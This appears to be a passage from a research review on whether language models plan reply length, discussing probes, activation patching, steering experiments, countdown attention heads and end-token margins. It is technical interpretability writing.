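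*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts that state a target length. Its method trains a model to meet such targets and to count the words in its own finished text. Probes estimated the actual length of Qwen2.5-7B's replies from the hidden state at the first generated token. They worked better on the LARFT-trained model than on the original or on a version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

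The researchers interpret the probe's higher accuracy after LARFT training as better planning, but the training could have produced the same result without improving planning. On a benchmark whose prompts state a target length, LARFT reduced the model's average deviation from that target from 31% to 11%. Because the actual lengths were closer to the requested ones, a probe that read only the requested number would also have become more accurate. The test used only 100 prompts.

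Another of their experiments shows more clearly that a model can have information about length without using it. They trained models only to count words in finished text, then measured how well the models met target lengths. Llama-3.2-3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B's rose only from 46.0 to 46.8. The counting practice did help once reinforcement learning rewarded the models for meeting the targets. Models that had both kinds of training scored 3.93 points higher on average than models that had only the reinforcement learning.

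### Testing whether the model uses the information

Activation patching can show whether a piece of information affects what a model writes. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the model continue. If the output changes to match the prompt the state came from, the model was using something in that state.

Hanna and Ameisen applied this to a task based on one of Dong's. Models read the opening of a story and added a sentence introducing an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of four animals Llama-3-8B would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the new animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the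 animal didn't change. The models could still draw on the rest of the original prompt, so they didn't depend on the information at its last token.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, similarly found that models writing rhyming couplets don't always use information that a probe can read from their internal states. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break after the first line could predict the word that would end the second. But patching the line break changed the rhyme in only one of them, Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of completions switched (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in these two models, so they seem to use that word directly rather than the information at the line break.

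A model's internal states at the end of a prompt could encode a length estimate that has no effect on the length of the reply. The model might select each token from the question and the text so far, without using the estimate, and stop when that process favours the end token. To test this, a researcher could take the states at the end of a prompt that usually gets a long reply, patch them into the end of a prompt that usually gets a short one, and check whether the reply gets longer.

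### Steering the length of a reply

Merzouk and colleagues tried a different intervention. A linear probe's weights define a direction in which the predicted length increases, and the researchers pushed Llama's hidden states along it at one layer during generation. The table shows the effect on GSM8K for two of the three layers they tried. Positive strengths push towards longer predicted lengths.

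| Strength | Layer 16: average tokens | Layer 16: replies at the limit | Layer 24: average tokens | Layer 24: replies at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 58.4 | 0.2% | 155.3 | 0.0% |
| −4 | 165.6 | 0.0% | 212.7 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 229.5 | 0.5% | 227.1 | 0.5% |
| +4 | 798.4 | 67.1% | 240.0 | 0.7% |
| +8 | 1,023.4 | 99.9% | 282.9 | 2.1% |

Steering at layer 24 changed average reply length smoothly from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. At layer 16, moderate steering towards longer replies was enough to make two thirds of them reach the length limit. At layer 8, the same steering made replies shorter.

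The researchers name several gaps in this evidence. They didn't test random directions as a control, so they can't say that the effect is specific to length. Pushing a model's states in almost any direction might change how much it writes, although the opposite effects of positive and negative pushes at layer 24 count somewhat against this. They chose that layer and range after seeing the results, and they didn't measure whether the steered answers were still correct. Most importantly, steering shows that the direction can affect length, but not that the model uses it without steering. Testing that would require patching or removing the natural activity along the direction.

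Steering also doesn't show why a reply gets longer. It might make the model add steps to its solution, or it might make the model less likely to stop after the solution is complete. The runaway replies at layer 16 look more like a failure to stop, but the study reports only their length and how predictable they were to the unsteered model. Marking where each steered reply first gave the right answer would show whether the added text came before or after that point.

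### Counting down to a known length

The clearest evidence that a model uses information about length comes from tasks that specify the length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, the model almost always produced the exact number requested.

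The researchers used activation patching to find out where the model kept the target length. Suppose the model's 10-word sentence and its 6-word sentence begin with the same five words. The researchers stopped the 10-word sentence after those five words and replaced the state at "-word" in its prompt with the state from the 6-word prompt. This greatly raised the score of "telescope" as the next word, so the copied state affected when the sentence would end. Patching worked up to layer 18 and had almost no effect in later layers.

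Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that layer 18 reads the target length from the prompt. Three of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, respond to the target length. The researchers call these countdown heads. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output grows as the sentence proceeds and peaks just before the target length. The researchers identified the heads by the size of their output rather than by switching them off, so the evidence for them is less direct than the evidence for the stored target.

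The target doesn't have to be explicit. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third string would end at about the same length. Patching the closing marks of the first two strings changed where it predicted the third would end. The researchers also searched ordinary text for output from the heads that resembled their output near the end of a sentence, and found it near the ends of tweets, table cells and lines of haiku. In one conversation, the target was a number of coin tosses that the assistant had set in its own reply.

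All of these texts have a length fixed by an instruction, a format or earlier text, unlike a reply to a question about the largest planet. A model could perhaps count down through a format it had learned, such as an answer followed by five facts, and the coin-toss results suggest that it could also use a number stated in its own reply as a target. But the study doesn't test replies without a fixed length, so it doesn't show that the countdown heads help determine when an ordinary answer ends.

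### Recognising the end of a line

Text can also end because its form is complete. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models finish rhyming couplets by breaking the models' internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one concept. As the second line nears its end, "near end of line" features become active and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound to rhyme with. They report that once the rhyme is complete, "end of line" features cause the model to end the line.

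This stopping mechanism depends on what the model has just written. If a similar mechanism detects when an answer is complete, a weak signal from it could make the end token too unlikely, and the reply would continue without any plan to add more. This is only a possibility, since ending a line of verse is different from ending a reply.

### A strict definition of planning

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word or idea causes the model to produce it. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write earlier text that suits that word or idea.

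The simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes the article, and they help it choose "an" over "a". Suppressing such features made "an" less likely where it was correct. The later word therefore affected the choice of an earlier one, which meets both conditions.

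Couplets were harder. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words had, so the models had planned forward but not backward.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar standard. Suppressing an early feature that represents a later token must change the next token and at least one token in between, and must remove the later token from the output. In one example that bears directly on stopping, Gemma-2-2B was writing a line of Python to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which requires a "1" near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was already active several tokens earlier. When the researchers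 suppressed it, the model closed the bracket where it would have written a comma, which ended the function sooner.

This is a single case about one token, and the missing code was necessary, but it shows how content selection can keep a reply going. A planned caveat could delay the end token in the same way, by making another token more probable until the model has written the caveat.

Forward planning of length would mean that an internal state causes the reply to end around a certain point. Backward planning would mean that the state also shapes the text before that point, for example by leading the model to choose two arguments instead of five. Dunefsky's patching is evidence of forward planning, but it couldn't test backward planning because it used only pairs of sentences with identical earlier words. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results because they haven't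 shown that the model uses the estimate.

### The end-token margin

A probe estimates how much text remains, while the model decides only whether to stop at the next step. A useful measure of that decision is the end-token margin, which is the end token's score minus the highest score of any other token:

$$M = z_{\text{end}} - \max_{v \neq \text{end}} z_v$$

If the software always picks the token with the highest score, the reply ends as soon as M is above zero. If only one other token has any real chance, the stop probability is

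$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

The stop probability is 50% when the margin M is 0, about 27% when M is −1 and about 2% when M is −4. It is lower for the same margin if several other tokens are plausible.

The margin shows how close the model came to stopping. Margins of −10 and −20 both give a stop probability near zero, but the second would need to increase twice as much to reach zero. MinimalLM, the early-stop system described earlier, works by closing this gap.

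The margin does not always indicate how much text remains. It may be strongly negative when an answer needs only its final full stop, which is a single token. In the middle of a reply, a model may come close to stopping at the end of a sentence and then write another 200 tokens. Measuring both the margin and the remaining length at the same point is therefore more informative than measuring either alone.

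### Reading the estimate at the sufficiency boundary

A length estimate that exists before the first word could mean that the model has already chosen extra content or that it tends to stop late. Suppose a model answers trivia questions in 10 tokens and then adds 40 more on average because its stop probability is low, without having selected any of that content in advance. A probe at the end of the prompt would learn to predict about 50 tokens, as it would for a model that had planned 40 tokens of background facts.

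For a more informative test, researchers could train a remaining-length probe on ordinary replies and have annotators mark the sufficiency boundaries in new replies without seeing the probe's estimates. They would then record the estimate and the end-token margin at each boundary. Different combinations of these two values would suggest different causes for the text that follows.

| Estimate at the boundary | End-token margin | What it suggests |
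|---|---|---|
| Many tokens remain | strongly negative | more content already selected, or a learned habit of continuing |
| Almost none remain | slightly negative | the model nearly stopped, and the extra text wasn't settled in advance |
| Almost none remain | strongly negative | a fault in producing the end token |
| Many tokens remain | positive | the estimate doesn't govern stopping at this point |

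The first row is still ambiguous because the probe is trained on replies that may already contain excess. If a model adds 40 tokens after a random half of its answers and stops after the others, the probe's best estimate at every boundary is 20. If the model instead adds the 40 tokens depending on the question, the estimates should cluster near 0 and 40 and predict which replies continue. The spread of the estimates is therefore more informative than their average.

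If a model always adds 40 tokens, the estimate would be 40 under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could adapt the control suggested for forced-prefix tests by replacing the stored values for the question with values from a narrower question and checking whether the estimate shrinks along with the added text.

Merzouk's results suggest that a probe trained on text that contains no excess, such as counting exercises, would fail when applied to conversation. When the researchers tested probes on data sets other than the ones they had trained them on, probes trained on counting tasks beat the best single guess in only 2 of 28 cases, compared with 29 of 44 for probes trained on natural language.

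The probe may also be too imprecise for this test. Even on GSM8K, its estimates for Llama were off by 37 tokens on average, while Han's variants differed by roughly 10 to 30 tokens in Qwen's complete replies. A single estimate would be too noisy to detect excess on that scale, so the test would need to average over many replies. It would also need to compare the boundary with the ends of earlier sentences, in case the probe responds to the full stop rather than the completed answer.

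One of the replies that Merzouk and colleagues print shows what this test might find, though they didn't run it. Qwen3-4B was solving a problem about someone's age. As it finished writing the number in "25 years old", the probe estimated that about 6 tokens remained, but there were 807. The estimate rose to 71 at the paragraph break and to 277 at the next word, "Wait".

We would expect this pattern if the model was close to finishing and then continued without having planned to. However, the researchers chose this reply from those where the probe had done worst, so a low estimate is less surprising than it would be in a typical reply. The model also later wrote "that can't be right", so the answer may have been wrong, in which case the reply hadn't yet reached a sufficiency boundary. A proper test would use answers known to be correct, in replies chosen without regard to the probe's error.
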